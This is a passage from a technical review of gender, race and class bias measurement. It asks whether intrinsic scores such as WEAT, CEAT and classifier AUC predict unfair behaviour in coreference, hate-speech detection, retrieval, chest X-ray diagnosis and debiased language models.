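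A second test, based on WEAT, shows why a low bias score can be misleading. It counts how many of 48 occupations are closer to words for the gender stereotypically associated with them. The eight best-ranked models matched the stereotype for 94% to 98% of occupations. Four other models placed every occupation closer to the female words, even when the text added that the person was a man. They therefore matched the stereotype only for the 18 stereotypically female occupations (38%). Their cosines hardly responded to gender, so this low score is not evidence that they are fair or that they reverse the stereotype.

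Uriot also tried to reduce bias by adding the sentence "This person's gender is unknown" as context. For the best-ranked model, agreement with the stereotype fell from 96% to 69%. Several weaker models instead moved every occupation toward the female words, perhaps because the word "gender" affected their embeddings but "unknown" did not.

In a small search example using a query about senior army personnel, each of five sentences about a man ranked above the matching sentence about a woman. Yet the top ten results contained three sentences about men, three about women and four that were neutral. The consistently higher similarity scores for sentences about men did not change how many sentences about each gender reached the top ten, though a shorter list could have been less balanced.

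### Interpreting a pair of scores

No fixed cut-off divides high scores from low ones. An association is reasonably clear if it is significant and keeps its sign with several word lists. Extractability is clear if the AUC on held-out items is well above the AUC with shuffled labels. Low scores are weaker evidence. Schröder and colleagues point out that WEAT cannot prove that a stereotype is absent. A classifier may also fail because it is too simple or has too little training data.

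Before interpreting a disagreement, a researcher should check whether both methods scored the same items. If they did and the targets are the two genders, a strong association with a low AUC should be rare. When it happens, the likely causes are too little training data or an association that came from a few unusual items.

| Association score | Classifier AUC | What the result supports | Next test to run |
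|---|---|---|---|
| High | High | The embedding contains gender information, and the tested items differ in their association with gender. A later system could use either. | Change only the gender cues in real inputs, such as résumés, and compare the system's outputs. |
| High | Low | The tested topics or products have a gendered association, but the classifier could not recover gender from its own items. | Check the mean cosines for each pair of sets, then retrain the classifier with more data and score the same items with both methods. |
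| Low | High | Gender is recoverable, but the chosen word lists do not capture how it is represented. | Repeat the association test with names and other attribute sets, and compute the AUC within each occupation or topic. |
| Low | Low | Neither method found gender information. The embedding may contain little of it, or may represent meaning poorly. | Run flowers against insects and classify words that are gendered by definition. If both work, try several non-linear classifiers. |

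## Do models with higher bias scores behave less fairly?

A strong gender association or a high classifier AUC shows that an embedding contains gender information that a later system could use. To test whether systems do use it, researchers can correlate two scores across many models: an intrinsic score, which measures bias in the embedding, and an extrinsic score, which measures how differently the system treats women and men. If the intrinsic score predicts unfair behaviour, models with higher intrinsic scores should also have higher extrinsic scores.

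### WEAT scores and two language tasks

In *Intrinsic Bias Metrics Do Not Correlate with Application Bias*, Goldfarb-Tarrant, Marchant and colleagues (2021) compared bias scores with how fairly the models behaved, across hundreds of trained models. They counted 34 papers at language-technology and fairness conferences since January 2020 that had used WEAT or SEAT, but they knew of no research confirming that debiasing an embedding reduces bias in the applications built on it.

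The researchers trained embeddings with two algorithms, word2vec and fastText. FastText builds a word's vector partly from the letter sequences inside it. To get a wide range of bias scores, they made many more and less biased versions of each embedding, either by removing sentences from the training text or by adjusting the vectors after training. They calculated the WEAT effect size of each version and then trained a system on that version.

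One task was coreference resolution, working out which word a pronoun refers to. The test sentences came from WinoBias, a dataset that matches stereotyped sentences, in which "he" might refer to a physician, with anti-stereotyped ones, in which "she" does. The extrinsic score is the system's performance on the stereotyped sentences minus its performance on the anti-stereotyped ones. The other task was detecting hate speech in English and Spanish tweets, where the extrinsic score compares performance on tweets that target different groups, such as men and women. For both tasks, the researchers measured recall (the true positive rate) and precision (the share of the system's positive answers that are correct).

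The relationship was clearest in coreference. With word2vec, higher WEAT scores went with moderately larger gaps in precision and recall, but fastText showed no significant correlation. English hate speech detection showed no overall correlation with either algorithm. In Spanish, the correlations were absent, negative or confined to one small subset, which the researchers attributed to noise.

The flat result for English hate speech combines two opposite patterns. The recall gap rose with the WEAT score among embeddings whose vectors the researchers had moved after training, but fell among those whose training text they had changed. So the same WEAT score can mean different things depending on how an embedding came to have it. Even the unaltered embeddings led to different results with the same training tweets. Precision was 10 points higher for tweets targeting men than for tweets targeting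 women with fastText, but 4 points lower with word2vec.

Goldfarb-Tarrant and colleagues advise against using WEAT to measure progress in debiasing and recommend testing applications directly. Their results are good evidence against relying on the standard WEAT lists but weaker evidence against association tests in general, because those lists compare math with arts or career with family, while WinoBias uses occupations such as physician and secretary.

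### Nineteen language models

Cao, Pruksachatkun and colleagues (2022) made a similar comparison in *On the Intrinsic and Extrinsic Fairness Evaluation Metrics for Contextualized Language Representations*, using 19 pretrained language models, including versions of BERT, RoBERTa and GPT-2. They did not alter the models to make them more or less biased.

Their intrinsic scores included CEAT, the version of WEAT that samples words in real sentences, and the increased log probability score (ILPS), which measures how much a word such as "woman" raises the probability that the model fills a blank with, for example, a pleasant word. Two of the extrinsic scores measured how often classifiers trained to detect toxic comments and hate speech mislabelled harmless text that mentioned a group. The others measured the toxicity and sentiment of text the models generated.

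For every measure, Cao and colleagues calculated a score for each group and then the variance of those scores. When the only groups are men and women, the variance depends on how far apart their scores are, not on which is higher.

These are the correlations for gender:

| Extrinsic measure | CEAT, pleasant and unpleasant words | ILPS | CEAT, toxic and non-toxic words |
|---|---|---|---|
| Toxicity classifier | −0.12 | 0.26 | 0.04 |
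| Hate speech classifier | −0.12 | 0.10 | 0.17 |
| Toxicity of generated text | 0.21 | −0.28 | 0.91 |
| Sentiment of generated text | −0.03 | 0.54 | −0.46 |

The researchers repeated the analysis for race and religion. With the original word lists, the 24 correlations ranged from −0.58 to 0.73, and only 11 were positive. A third intrinsic measure tests whether a model assigns higher probability to stereotyped sentences than to anti-stereotyped ones. It did no better, and its correlation with gender stereotypes in generated text was −0.32.

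Cao and colleagues suspected that pleasantness and toxicity were different, so for the last column they replaced CEAT's pleasant and unpleasant words with 20 toxic and 20 non-toxic ones. All three correlations with toxicity measures rose, one of them to 0.91. That value comes from 12 models, because the researchers left seven unsuitable ones out of the text-generation tests. A correlation that high is very unlikely to be due to chance, but variances exaggerate extreme cases, and one or two unusual models can largely determine the correlation in such a small group.

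### Measuring the same bias on both sides

In *Analyzing Correlations Between Intrinsic and Extrinsic Bias Metrics of Static Word Embeddings*, Katô and Miyao (2024) addressed the problem of mismatched word lists by rerunning the English experiments of Goldfarb-Tarrant and colleagues with lists drawn from the extrinsic tests. For coreference, the target sets were the stereotypically male and female jobs in WinoBias, and the attribute sets were "he" and "him" against "she" and "her". For hate speech, they chose words typical of hateful or harmless tweets, and words typical of tweets about men or women.

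They used 45 embeddings with varying amounts of bias and calculated rank correlations. The ranges below cover both embedding algorithms and all the performance measures:

| Extrinsic score | WEAT with matched lists | WEAT with standard gender lists |
|---|---|---|
| Gap in coreference | 0.83 to 0.91 | −0.22 to 0.11 |
| Gap in hate speech detection | −0.14 to 0.33 | −0.25 to 0.24 |

They also tested an intrinsic score based on a classifier. For coreference, they trained logistic regression to separate "he" and "him" from "she" and "her", then compared the probabilities it gave to male and female jobs. This method uses a gender classifier as an association test and does not report an AUC. Its correlations with the coreference gap were between 0.56 and 0.67, lower than WEAT's, perhaps because the classifier had only four training words.

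The coreference result shows that an association score can predict behaviour very well, at least when the task depends on almost the same association. To link "she" to "physician", the system has to relate a pronoun to an occupation, and the matched WEAT measures how close those words are. Hate speech detection depends less directly on such associations. Katô and Miyao suggest that matching may fail there because a hateful word does not always make a tweet hateful, and WEAT measures only the words.

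The comparison between matched and standard lists is confounded because Katô and Miyao used each set of lists to alter the embeddings as well as to measure them. They found high correlations in embeddings where they had strengthened or weakened the link between jobs and pronouns, and near-zero correlations where they had changed the associations of words about careers, math and arts, changes that may have had little effect on the associations of jobs. Computing both WEAT scores on the same embeddings would separate the effect of the measurement from the effect of the alteration.

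A model with a bias score of zero can still behave unfairly, even when bias scores and performance gaps have a correlation of 0.9. In the word2vec results, an embedding with a matched WEAT score of zero still had a coreference gap of about 0.1 in F1, a measure that combines precision and recall.

### Association scores and retrieval

The strongest positive results come from systems that add no further training. Ghate, Charlesworth and colleagues (2025), in *Biases Propagate in Encoder-based Vision-Language Models*, studied two versions of the image-and-text model CLIP and one of a similar model, BLIP-2. Their social groups were Asian, Black and White men and women. One of their experiments worked as follows:

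1. Take 1,000 face images for a group, such as Black women.
2. Calculate each image's SC-EAT score (the same formula as SC-WEAT), using sentences with the 25 most positive and 25 most negative words in a lexicon that people had rated.
3. Use the image as a search query and retrieve the 500 closest sentences from about 20,000 built with the same lexicon.
4. Average the ratings of the words in those sentences, and correlate the averages with the SC-EAT scores across the 1,000 images.

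Across 114 analyses, including searches from text to images, the rank correlation averaged 0.83, with a standard deviation of 0.10. Of these, 42 were baselines that tested, for example, whether pleasant pictures retrieve pleasant words. For the four kinds of experiment on bias, the average correlations were between 0.78 and 0.91.

High correlations are unsurprising here because both scores depend on cosines between the same image and sentences from the same lexicon. Ghate and colleagues reply that the link is not trivial, since its strength varied between groups. When BLIP-2 retrieved photographs using phrases that named a group, the correlation was 0.86 for White women but 0.51 for Asian men. The experiment is still a useful check on search systems that rank by cosine, and it supports using an association score to predict what such a system will return.

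Ghate and colleagues calculated correlations across images or phrases within each model, so their results do not show that models with higher bias scores behave less fairly. Suppose three images have association scores of 0.1, 0.2 and 0.3 in one model and retrieve words with average positivity ratings of 0.5, 0.6 and 0.7. In a second model, the scores are 0.4, 0.5 and 0.6 and the ratings are 0.2, 0.3 and 0.4. The correlation within each model is 1, yet the model with higher association scores retrieves less positive words. With only three models, Ghate and colleagues could not test the relationship between models. Correlations tended to be higher in the larger CLIP model than in the smaller one, so its retrieval results followed its association scores more closely, which could happen whether those associations were strong or weak.

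### Chilean surnames in eight language models

The most recent comparison, *Status Association Does Not Reliably Predict Decision Leakage* (Abdullah X, 2026), tested whether eight language models associate certain Chilean surnames with high status, and whether the same surnames affect the models' decisions. Earlier research had found that surnames in Santiago cluster by wealth and neighbourhood. The 2026 study is only indirect evidence about WEAT, because it prompted models rather than measuring embeddings, and studied social class rather than gender.

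The study measured association by having each model divide 100 probability points among levels of university prestige, and among types of secondary school, for a person with a given surname. Elite surnames received between 6 and 62 more high-status points than common ones, depending on the model. It measured decisions by having the models score 192 invented profiles for university admission, jobs, research fellowships or legal aid, with only the name changed. The average score difference between elite and common surnames ranged from −1.4 to 0.5 points. Gemini 3.6 Flash had the strongest association, at 62 points, but its average score difference was −0.01.

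Across the eight models, the correlation between association and decision effect was 0.20 (*p* = 0.63). Abdullah X cautions that eight models give an imprecise estimate. The 95% confidence interval, by the usual approximation, runs from −0.59 to 0.79, which includes both a strong positive link and a fairly strong negative one. The models used the scoring scale very differently, and replacing the raw decision effects with the standardized ones the study also reports makes the correlation negative, at about −0.19.

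The individual decision effects are more informative than the correlation. For five of the models, the study established that the effect was smaller than a tenth of a standard deviation. These models clearly had the association, but it barely affected their decisions, at least when they scored structured profiles with explicit evidence. However, hardly any model discriminated, so the association score had almost no variation in behaviour to predict. The study cannot show whether the score would predict unfairness in a task where models do discriminate.

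### Classifier AUC and gaps in diagnosis

For classifier AUC, the closest evidence comes from medical imaging. A neural network that diagnoses chest X-rays converts each image into an embedding, a vector of features, and a final layer turns this vector into a diagnosis. Researchers can keep the features fixed, train a new classifier to predict the patient's sex, age or race from them, and compare that classifier's AUC with gaps in diagnostic accuracy between patient groups.

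Glocker, Jones and colleagues (2023) explain in *Algorithmic encoding of protected characteristics in chest X-ray disease detection models* why a high AUC for predicting sex from a network's features does not show that its final layer uses information about sex. Suppose a network computes two independent features, *x*₁ and *x*₂, with the same normal distribution. The disease score is *x*₁ + *x*₂, and patients are female when *x*₁ − *x*₂ is positive and male when it is negative. A new classifier can identify sex perfectly by weighting the same features differently, but the disease score is unrelated to sex.

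They also found that part of the gap between groups can come from the test data. In one of their datasets, 33% of the scans from Black patients and 41% of those from White patients showed fluid around the lungs, and the Black patients were several years younger on average. When they resampled the test sets to even out such differences, the gaps in true and false positive rates shrank but did not disappear.

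Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *The limits of fair medical imaging AI in real-world generalization*, made the most direct comparison between models. They trained 3,456 networks on chest X-rays from a Boston hospital, varying the diagnosis, the training method and its settings. For each network they measured the AUC for predicting a patient attribute from the features. They compared it with the gap in underdiagnosis, meaning how much more often the network missed disease in one group than in another. In the five cases for which they give correlations, networks with a higher AUC had larger gaps:

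| Diagnosis | Attribute | Correlation between AUC and gap |
|---|---|---|
| No disease found | Age | 0.82 |
| No disease found | Sex and race combined | 0.81 |
| Enlarged heart | Age | 0.81 |
| Fluid around the lungs | Race | 0.71 |
| Collapsed lung | Sex | 0.59 |

The correlation for sex alone is the lowest of the five. Its *p*-value of 0.0023 implies about 24 data points, so the 95% confidence interval is roughly 0.24 to 0.80.

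AUC also helped to predict fairness at other hospitals. Yang and colleagues tested their networks on X-rays from these hospitals, in 42 combinations of dataset, diagnosis and attribute. Choosing the network whose features revealed least about the attribute led to smaller fairness gaps there than choosing the one with the smallest gap on the original data. This is stronger evidence than a correlation on one dataset because the researchers did not use results from the new hospitals to choose the network.

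*Detecting shortcut learning for fair medical AI using shortcut testing* proposes checking whether a network's unfairness rises and falls with how well its features encode an attribute. If it does, the network is probably using that attribute as a shortcut to the diagnosis. The correlation could also have a common cause, such as longer training that increases both the unfairness and the encoding.

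Later studies compared different attributes within the same models, with much less encouraging results. Askari and Golnari (2026), in *Demographic Encoding is Not Exposure*, trained small diagnostic classifiers on features from existing image models. The table shows their results for two of these models on X-rays from CheXpert, a Stanford dataset:

| Attribute | AUC, BiomedCLIP | AUC, RAD-DINO | Underdiagnosis gap, BiomedCLIP | Underdiagnosis gap, RAD-DINO |
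|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sex | 0.89 | 1.00 | near zero | near zero |
| Race (gap: Black vs White) | 0.68 | 0.78 | 0.095 | 0.106 |
| Age (gap: under 40 vs largest group) | 0.78 | 0.90 | 0.167 | 0.136 |

Sex was the easiest attribute to recover and had the smallest gap. For age, RAD-DINO had a higher AUC than BiomedCLIP but a smaller gap. The AUCs for race and age average over several groups, so they are not strictly comparable with the AUC for sex. But this is unlikely to explain why sex had a near-perfect AUC and almost no gap.

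Kim, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Encoding Versus Linear Use of Patient Characteristics in Chest X-Ray Foundation Models*, found a similar difference between how well a characteristic could be recovered and how much diagnosis depended on it, in a panel of up to nine models. Sex was recoverable with an average AUC of 0.94, but removing its linear signal lowered the AUC of the diagnoses by less than 0.001. Heart failure was harder to recover (0.77), but removing it lowered the AUC by 0.018. A model's dependence on race also did not match the difference in its diagnostic AUC between racial groups. Of the six models they tested for dependence, the one that depended least on race had one of the largest differences.

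These results don't contradict those of Yang and colleagues. Within a set of similar networks, a higher AUC for age can go with a larger age gap, even though sex is easy to recover in all of them and causes no gap. Yang and colleagues trained the features for the diagnosis, so training favored encoding age if age helped predict disease, whereas the later studies mostly used features from models trained for other purposes. Those features may encode sex just because it is visible in the image.

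*Demographic bias of expert-level vision-language foundation models in medical imaging* compares a chest X-ray model with radiologists. The model encoded far more demographic information than the radiologists could recognize, and its underdiagnosis gaps were larger. But a neural network and a radiologist differ in so many other ways that this comparison can't isolate the effect of the encoding.

### What an AUC can rule out

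A short argument shows why a low AUC is more informative about fairness than a high one. Consider only the people who should get a positive answer, such as surgeons in a test of occupation prediction. Suppose the system says yes to 71% of the men and 54.5% of the women, as in the Bias in Bios example. Its answer is then also a crude gender classifier, because a "yes" is more likely to come from a man. Its AUC for gender, counting ties as half, is (1 + 0.71 − 0.545)/2, or 0.58. The best possible gender classifier using the same input must do at least as well. Rearranging gives

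$$|\text{TPR gap}|\le 2\,\text{AUC}_{\text{best}}-1$$

where AUC_best is the AUC of the best possible gender classifier among people with that true label. The formula assumes that the system receives nothing except the embedding and applies the same rule to everyone. An AUC_best of 0.55 limits the TPR gap to 10 percentage points. An AUC_best of 0.94 allows any gap from 0 to 88 points, so it says almost nothing about how fair the system is.

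If embeddings have the same distribution for women and men with the same true label, AUC_best is 0.5 and the gap must be zero. *Are demographically invariant models and representations in medical imaging fair?* (2023) likewise says that this invariance makes error rates equal, but concludes that it is neither necessary nor sufficient for fairness, because a model may need some demographic information to diagnose everyone well.

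In practice, nobody knows the best possible classifier, so an AUC of 0.55 from a linear one does not guarantee a small gap.

### How a study can miss a real link

Low correlations could mean that bias scores don't predict behaviour, but they could also result from how the researchers made the comparison, such as using word lists that don't match the task. Suppose that the association between jobs and gender has a correlation of 0.6 with a hiring system's TPR gap, and that a WEAT score for math and arts has a correlation of 0.3 with the job association. If the WEAT score is related to the TPR gap only through the job association, the correlation between them is 0.6 × 0.3, or 0.18.

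A narrow range of models also lowers a correlation. If the relationship is linear with constant scatter, and the intrinsic scores in a new set of models have *u* times the standard deviation of those in the original set, a correlation of *r* becomes

$$r'=\frac{r\,u}{\sqrt{1-r^2+r^2u^2}}$$

A correlation of 0.9 among embeddings that researchers have deliberately spread out would fall to 0.46 among ordinary models with a quarter of the spread. This could explain some of the difference between the matched results of Katô and Miyao and the results for 19 unaltered language models. AUC has a similar problem when gender is easy to recover, because if every model has an AUC between 0.98 and 1, there is little variation to correlate with anything.

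The third reason is that both WEAT and extrinsic scores are noisy. WEAT scores vary with the choice and number of words. Cao and colleagues had GPT-2 complete five prompts 100 times each, and the share of completions with negative sentiment rose from 4.6% to 15.6% when they changed only the setting that controls randomness. When they filtered biased prompts out of the religion test, the correlation between CEAT and sentiment went from −0.42 to 0.11. Katô and Miyao retrained their systems ten times on the same unaltered embeddings, and the extrinsic scores varied from run to run.

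The effect of noise can be calculated from each score's reliability, the share of its variance that comes from real differences between models. If the errors in the two scores are independent of each other and of the true values, they add to the variance of each score but not to the covariance between them. The observed correlation is therefore smaller than the true one:

$$r_{\text{observed}}=r_{\text{true}}\sqrt{\text{rel}_{\text{intrinsic}}\times\text{rel}_{\text{extrinsic}}}$$

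This shrinkage is called attenuation. With a true correlation of 0.6 and reliabilities of 0.5 and 0.6, the observed correlation is 0.6 × √0.30, or about 0.33.

A study needs about 20 models to have an 80% chance of detecting a correlation of 0.6 at the 5% significance level, and about 70 to have the same chance of detecting one of 0.33. With 19 models, the chance of detecting a correlation of 0.33 is only about 28%. Combining the mismatched lists above with the same two reliabilities lowers the expected correlation to 0.10, which is hard to tell from zero even with hundreds of models.

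Researchers can estimate the reliability of each score by measuring it twice. For the intrinsic score, they can split the word lists in half, compute WEAT with each half and correlate the results across models. This gives the reliability of a half-length test, which is usually lower than that of the full test. For the extrinsic score, they can retrain each system with a different random seed and correlate the results in the same way. Dividing the observed correlation between the two scores by the square root of the product of their reliabilities estimates the true correlation, but the estimate will be very uncertain if the reliabilities are low or there are few models.

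Attenuation shrinks correlations toward zero but does not, on average, reverse them, so it doesn't explain the opposite patterns that Goldfarb-Tarrant and colleagues found in English hate speech. It also can't explain the near-zero sex gaps in chest X-ray models with an AUC close to 1, because noise in a correlation doesn't affect whether a particular model has a gap.

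## Does changing the embedding change the system's behaviour?

To test whether an embedding affects a system's behaviour, researchers change the embedding, keep the rest of the system and its training data the same, and compare the outcomes. If the difference is larger than the normal variation between training runs, the change to the embedding caused it. Correlations across models don't show why biased embeddings and unfair systems go together, because models also differ in size, architecture and training text, any of which could affect both the embedding's bias score and the system's fairness score.

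Even when debiasing an embedding changes the system's behaviour, the reduction in measured bias may not be the cause. Debiasing alters many properties of the vectors at once, so it could lower a WEAT score and narrow a gap in true positive rate (TPR) for unrelated reasons. Experiments are most informative when they report several intrinsic scores alongside the system's behaviour.

### Debiasing that widened the gap

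Prost, Thain and Bolukbasi (2019), in *Debiasing Embeddings for Reduced Gender Bias in Text Classification*, trained a neural network to predict occupations from the Bias in Bios texts. The network received each biography as a sequence of GloVe vectors, which stayed fixed during training. They compared plain GloVe with three alternatives:

- **Scrubbing** deletes words such as "she" and "Mr" from the text and leaves the vectors alone.
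- **Standard debiasing**, the method of Bolukbasi and colleagues, removes the gender direction from neutral words but keeps it in words that are gendered by definition.
- **Strong debiasing** removes the gender direction from every word, which gives "he" and "she" the same vector.

After training each network, they trained a gender classifier on its last layer before the output. The TPR gap below is the absolute gap averaged over the 28 occupations.

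| Version | Occupation accuracy | TPR gap | Gender classifier accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain GloVe | 81.8% | 0.091 | 86% |
| Scrubbing | 80.4% | 0.070 | 68% |
| Standard debiasing | 80.7% | 0.119 | 88% |
| Strong debiasing | 81.7% | 0.069 | 66% |

Standard debiasing widened the gap by 31%, while strong debiasing narrowed it by 24% at almost no cost in accuracy.

To explain this, Prost and colleagues averaged the projections of each biography's words onto the gender direction. About 95% of the words are neutral, so they dominate the average. In plain GloVe, the average was −0.166 for men's biographies and −0.138 for women's (lower means more male), and the two distributions overlapped heavily. The gendered words alone separated men and women clearly. The neutral words added noise to that signal, and standard debiasing removes the noise.

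Suppose that 5 of a biography's 100 words are gendered, and that each has a projection of +0.3 if the subject is a woman and −0.3 if the subject is a man. These words move the biography's average projection up or down by 0.015. If the neutral words add normally distributed noise with a standard deviation of 0.02 to the average, it identifies the subject's gender with an AUC of 0.86. Setting the neutral words' projections to zero removes this noise and raises the AUC to 1.

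This may not be the whole explanation. The network has an attention layer, which learns how much weight to give each word, so it could learn to give "she" a high weight even with plain GloVe. The gender classifier's accuracy rose by only two points, and the study gives no margins of error.

Prost and colleagues also tested the two steps of strong debiasing separately. Giving both members of each gender pair the same vector narrowed the gap to 0.080. Removing the gender direction from every word widened it to 0.103, even though this reduces direct bias to zero. "He" and "she" still differ in other directions, and the network can use those differences.

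The four versions ranked in the same order by the gender classifier's accuracy as by the TPR gap. With only four versions, this would happen by chance one time in 24. Still, a score based on the gender direction would have shown standard debiasing as an improvement.

### An association test against a gender classifier

Orgad and colleagues approached the question from the other end. They debiased the data used to train a system, then measured how the model's internal vectors had changed. The system was RoBERTa with a linear last layer, and they fine-tuned it to predict occupations, which means that training updated the language model as well as the last layer. They compared the original biographies with three debiased versions:

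- **Subsampling** drops biographies until each occupation has equal numbers of women and men.
- **Oversampling** reaches the same balance by repeating biographies.
- **Scrubbing** removes first names and gendered words.

For the association test, the researchers used the CEAT test that compares names with career and family words, the only CEAT test that had detected bias in the original RoBERTa. They measured extractability by compression, which is higher when a classifier can learn gender from the vectors more easily. Each figure below is the average of ten training runs. The TPR correlation is the correlation between an occupation's TPR gap and its percentage of women, and the TPR sum is the sum of the absolute gaps for all occupations. Arrows show the change after the researchers froze the language model and retrained only the last layer on the original biographies.

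| Training data | CEAT | Compression | TPR correlation | TPR sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.22 | 4.12 | 0.76 → 0.78 | 2.39 → 2.48 |
| Subsampled | 0.22 | 3.57 | 0.32 → 0.70 | 1.60 → 2.16 |
| Scrubbed | 0.23 | 1.70 | 0.70 → 0.71 | 2.02 → 1.99 |
| Oversampled | 0.29 | 8.52 | 0.73 → 0.81 | 2.15 → 2.59 |

CEAT was almost the same for the first three models, although they behaved very differently. Subsampling, which appeared to be the best method, cut the TPR correlation from 0.76 to 0.32, but retraining the last layer brought it back to 0.70. Subsampling had not significantly reduced compression. The vectors still contained gender information, which the new layer learned to use. Orgad and colleagues call this superficial debiasing. Scrubbing lowered compression the most, and the model's behaviour hardly changed after retraining.

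The sum of the gaps suggests a less complete return. The subsampled model's total was 0.79 lower than the original model's before retraining and 0.32 lower afterwards, so about 40% of the improvement remained, compared with only about a sixth for the correlation.

The second task was coreference resolution on WinoBias, where the gender classifier predicted an occupation's stereotypical gender from the word's vector. Adding training sentences with the genders swapped lowered compression from 1.98 to 1.50 and cut the difference in F1 between stereotyped and anti-stereotyped sentences from 6.6 to 2.3 points. The difference was still only 3.7 points after retraining. Removing names from the training text instead raised compression slightly, to 2.07, but lowered CEAT from 0.35 to 0.31. After retraining, that model had the largest difference of all, 7.4 points compared with 6.1 for the original,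 so CEAT had changed in the wrong direction.

The next table gives the squared correlation (R²) between each intrinsic score and each extrinsic score across all training runs, before and after retraining. FPR is the false positive rate. Independence measures whether predictions differ by gender overall, and separation measures whether they differ by gender among people with the same true occupation. Sufficiency measures whether true occupations differ by gender among people who received the same prediction.

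| Extrinsic measure | Occupations, compression | Occupations, CEAT | Coreference, compression | Coreference, CEAT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| F1 difference | – | – | 0.82 → 0.71 | 0.25 → 0.01 |
| TPR, correlation | 0.05 → 0.30 | 0.04 → 0.05 | 0.22 → 0.01 | 0.01 → 0.01 |
| TPR, sum | 0.05 → 0.45 | 0.02 → 0.04 | 0.82 → 0.75 | 0.30 → 0.00 |
| FPR, correlation | 0.00 → 0.12 | 0.01 → 0.00 | 0.02 → 0.05 | 0.00 → 0.00 |
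| FPR, sum | 0.35 → 0.05 | 0.08 → 0.00 | 0.84 → 0.77 | 0.26 → 0.00 |
| Precision, correlation | 0.00 → 0.06 | 0.01 → 0.01 | 0.22 → 0.01 | 0.01 → 0.01 |
| Precision, sum | 0.15 → 0.29 | 0.03 → 0.05 | 0.82 → 0.75 | 0.30 → 0.00 |
| Independence | 0.25 → 0.38 | 0.05 → 0.01 | 0.78 → 0.73 | 0.36 → 0.00 |
| Separation | 0.07 → 0.17 | 0.05 → 0.01 | 0.84 → 0.78 | 0.26 → 0.01 |
| Sufficiency | 0.20 → 0.57 | 0.04 → 0.03 | 0.83 → 0.75 | 0.29 → 0.00 |

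Where either score was noticeably related to behaviour, compression nearly always had the stronger relationship. For occupations, though, compression accounted for only 5% of the variation in either TPR measure before retraining. It was a better indicator of what a new last layer could do with the same vectors than of how the system behaved as trained.

The high R² values for coreference also call for some caution, because the models form two clusters, those trained with gender-swapped sentences (compression about 1.5) and those trained without them (about 2.0). An R² of 0.82 therefore mostly reflects the success of one debiasing method.

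The comparison also gave compression an advantage over CEAT. Orgad and colleagues computed compression on the same biographies and sentences as the extrinsic scores, but computed CEAT on career and family words in Reddit comments. They suggest that this mismatch partly explains CEAT's poor results. Katô and Miyao found that WEAT tracked coreference gaps closely when its word lists matched the task, so a matched CEAT might have done much better. In the coreference experiment, the classifier predicted an occupation's stereotypical gender, which makes it similar to an association test.

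### Where extractability misled

Intrinsic scores fail most clearly in a version of the occupation experiment without fine-tuning. Orgad and colleagues left RoBERTa unchanged, with its compression of 10.1, and trained only the last layer. Subsampling the biographies lowered the TPR correlation from 0.84 to 0.16 and the sum of the gaps from 3.09 to 1.62, and slightly raised occupation accuracy. Both systems used the same embedding, so any intrinsic score would be the same for both.

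Low extractability did not guarantee the fairest behaviour either. Scrubbing had the lowest compression, but before retraining its TPR gaps were larger than those from subsampling. Scrubbing still left enough gender information for a classifier to identify gender with 68.8% accuracy, compared with 90.7% without scrubbing, because many of the remaining words correlated with gender. In simple word counts, "husband" and "children" were associated with women, and "software" and "sports" with men. Even among nurses, "midwife" was associated with women and "emergency" with men. Subsampling leaves such words in place but makes gender useless for guessing the occupation.

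False positive rates (FPRs) were another exception to the pattern. After retraining, the subsampled model had the largest summed FPR gap (0.081), although its compression was lower than the original model's. The oversampled model had by far the highest compression but the second-smallest FPR gap (0.068).

The relationship was also weaker in DeBERTa, a different language model, where R² for compression never exceeded 0.25. When Orgad and colleagues replaced the percentages of women in the training data with US labour statistics, compression no longer had any relationship with the TPR correlation.

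### Removing bias or hiding it

Tokpo, Delobelle and colleagues (2023), in *How Far Can It Go?*, debiased two language models, BERT and ALBERT, before fine-tuning them. They compared three methods:

- **Counterfactual data augmentation (CDA)** trains the model on text with the genders swapped.
- **Context-debias** retrains the model so that the vectors of stereotyped words are at right angles to those of gendered words.
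- **Sent-debias** removes a gender subspace from the vectors that the model outputs.

Their gender classifier learned from gendered words such as "she" and "man". They then applied it to stereotyped words such as "nurse" and "engineer" and counted how often it predicted the stereotypical gender. The extrinsic task was to predict 14 occupations from Bias in Bios, seven with mostly women and seven with mostly men. The last column below is the average change in the predicted probability when the gender words in a biography are swapped. *How Far Can It Go?* gives these results for BERT:

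| Model | SEAT effect size | Classifier accuracy on stereotypes | TPR gap | Change after swapping gender |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 1.68 | 78% | 0.135 | 0.051 |
| Context-debias | 0.26 | 62% | 0.140 | 0.051 |
| Sent-debias | 1.68 | 76% | 0.132 | 0.007 |
| CDA | 1.15 | 75% | 0.132 | 0.047 |

The TPR gaps have error margins of 0.02 to 0.03, so none of the methods clearly changed them. This is most striking for Context-debias, which greatly reduced both intrinsic scores. Tokpo and colleagues suggest the reason is that it used a limited list of words, which may not matter for predicting occupations. Fine-tuning on unbalanced biographies may also have restored the associations.

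Sent-debias mostly hid the bias. The classifier remained almost as accurate, but its predicted probabilities were on average only 0.02 away from 0.5, compared with 0.20 in the original model. The method shrank the differences between stereotypically male and female words without reversing many of them. A later classifier can undo this shrinkage with larger weights, and AUC would hardly change.

Yet Sent-debias nearly eliminated the effect of swapping gender words, a result not expected from either intrinsic score. One reason is that Sent-debias changes the vector of the whole text, while SEAT and the classifier used the vectors of single words. The TPR gap stayed the same, so most of it must come from differences between women's and men's biographies other than gender words.

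*On Transferability of Bias Mitigation Effects in Language Model Fine-Tuning* (2020) reports a more hopeful result. Researchers debiased language models while training them on one task, then fine-tuned them on another with a new last layer and no further debiasing, and the reduction in bias carried over. Orgad and colleagues warn that such reuse is risky if the original debiasing was superficial.

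### Large language models

Arzaghi, Farashah and colleagues (2026), in *Let's Unlearn Stereotypes Before Decision-Making*, tested whether debiasing a large language model makes decisions based on it fairer. They trained the model on questions that each had a stereotyped and an anti-stereotyped answer, such as "Who often has difficulty paying back their loan?" with the options "women" and "men". The training brought the probabilities of the two answers closer together and kept the model close to its original behaviour on neutral questions.

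The researchers then converted records from three datasets to text and used the models to predict employment, income or credit risk. In one setting, they made the predictions with logistic regression on the model's frozen embeddings. The last three columns below show the equalized odds difference before and after debiasing, which measures how much error rates differ between women and men.

| Model | Gap between answer probabilities | Employment | Income | Credit |
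|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1 | 0.560 → 0.059 | 0.268 → 0.258 | 0.312 → 0.291 | 0.171 → 0.152 |
| Gemma-2 | 0.614 → 0.092 | 0.264 → 0.248 | 0.291 → 0.288 | 0.094 → 0.141 |
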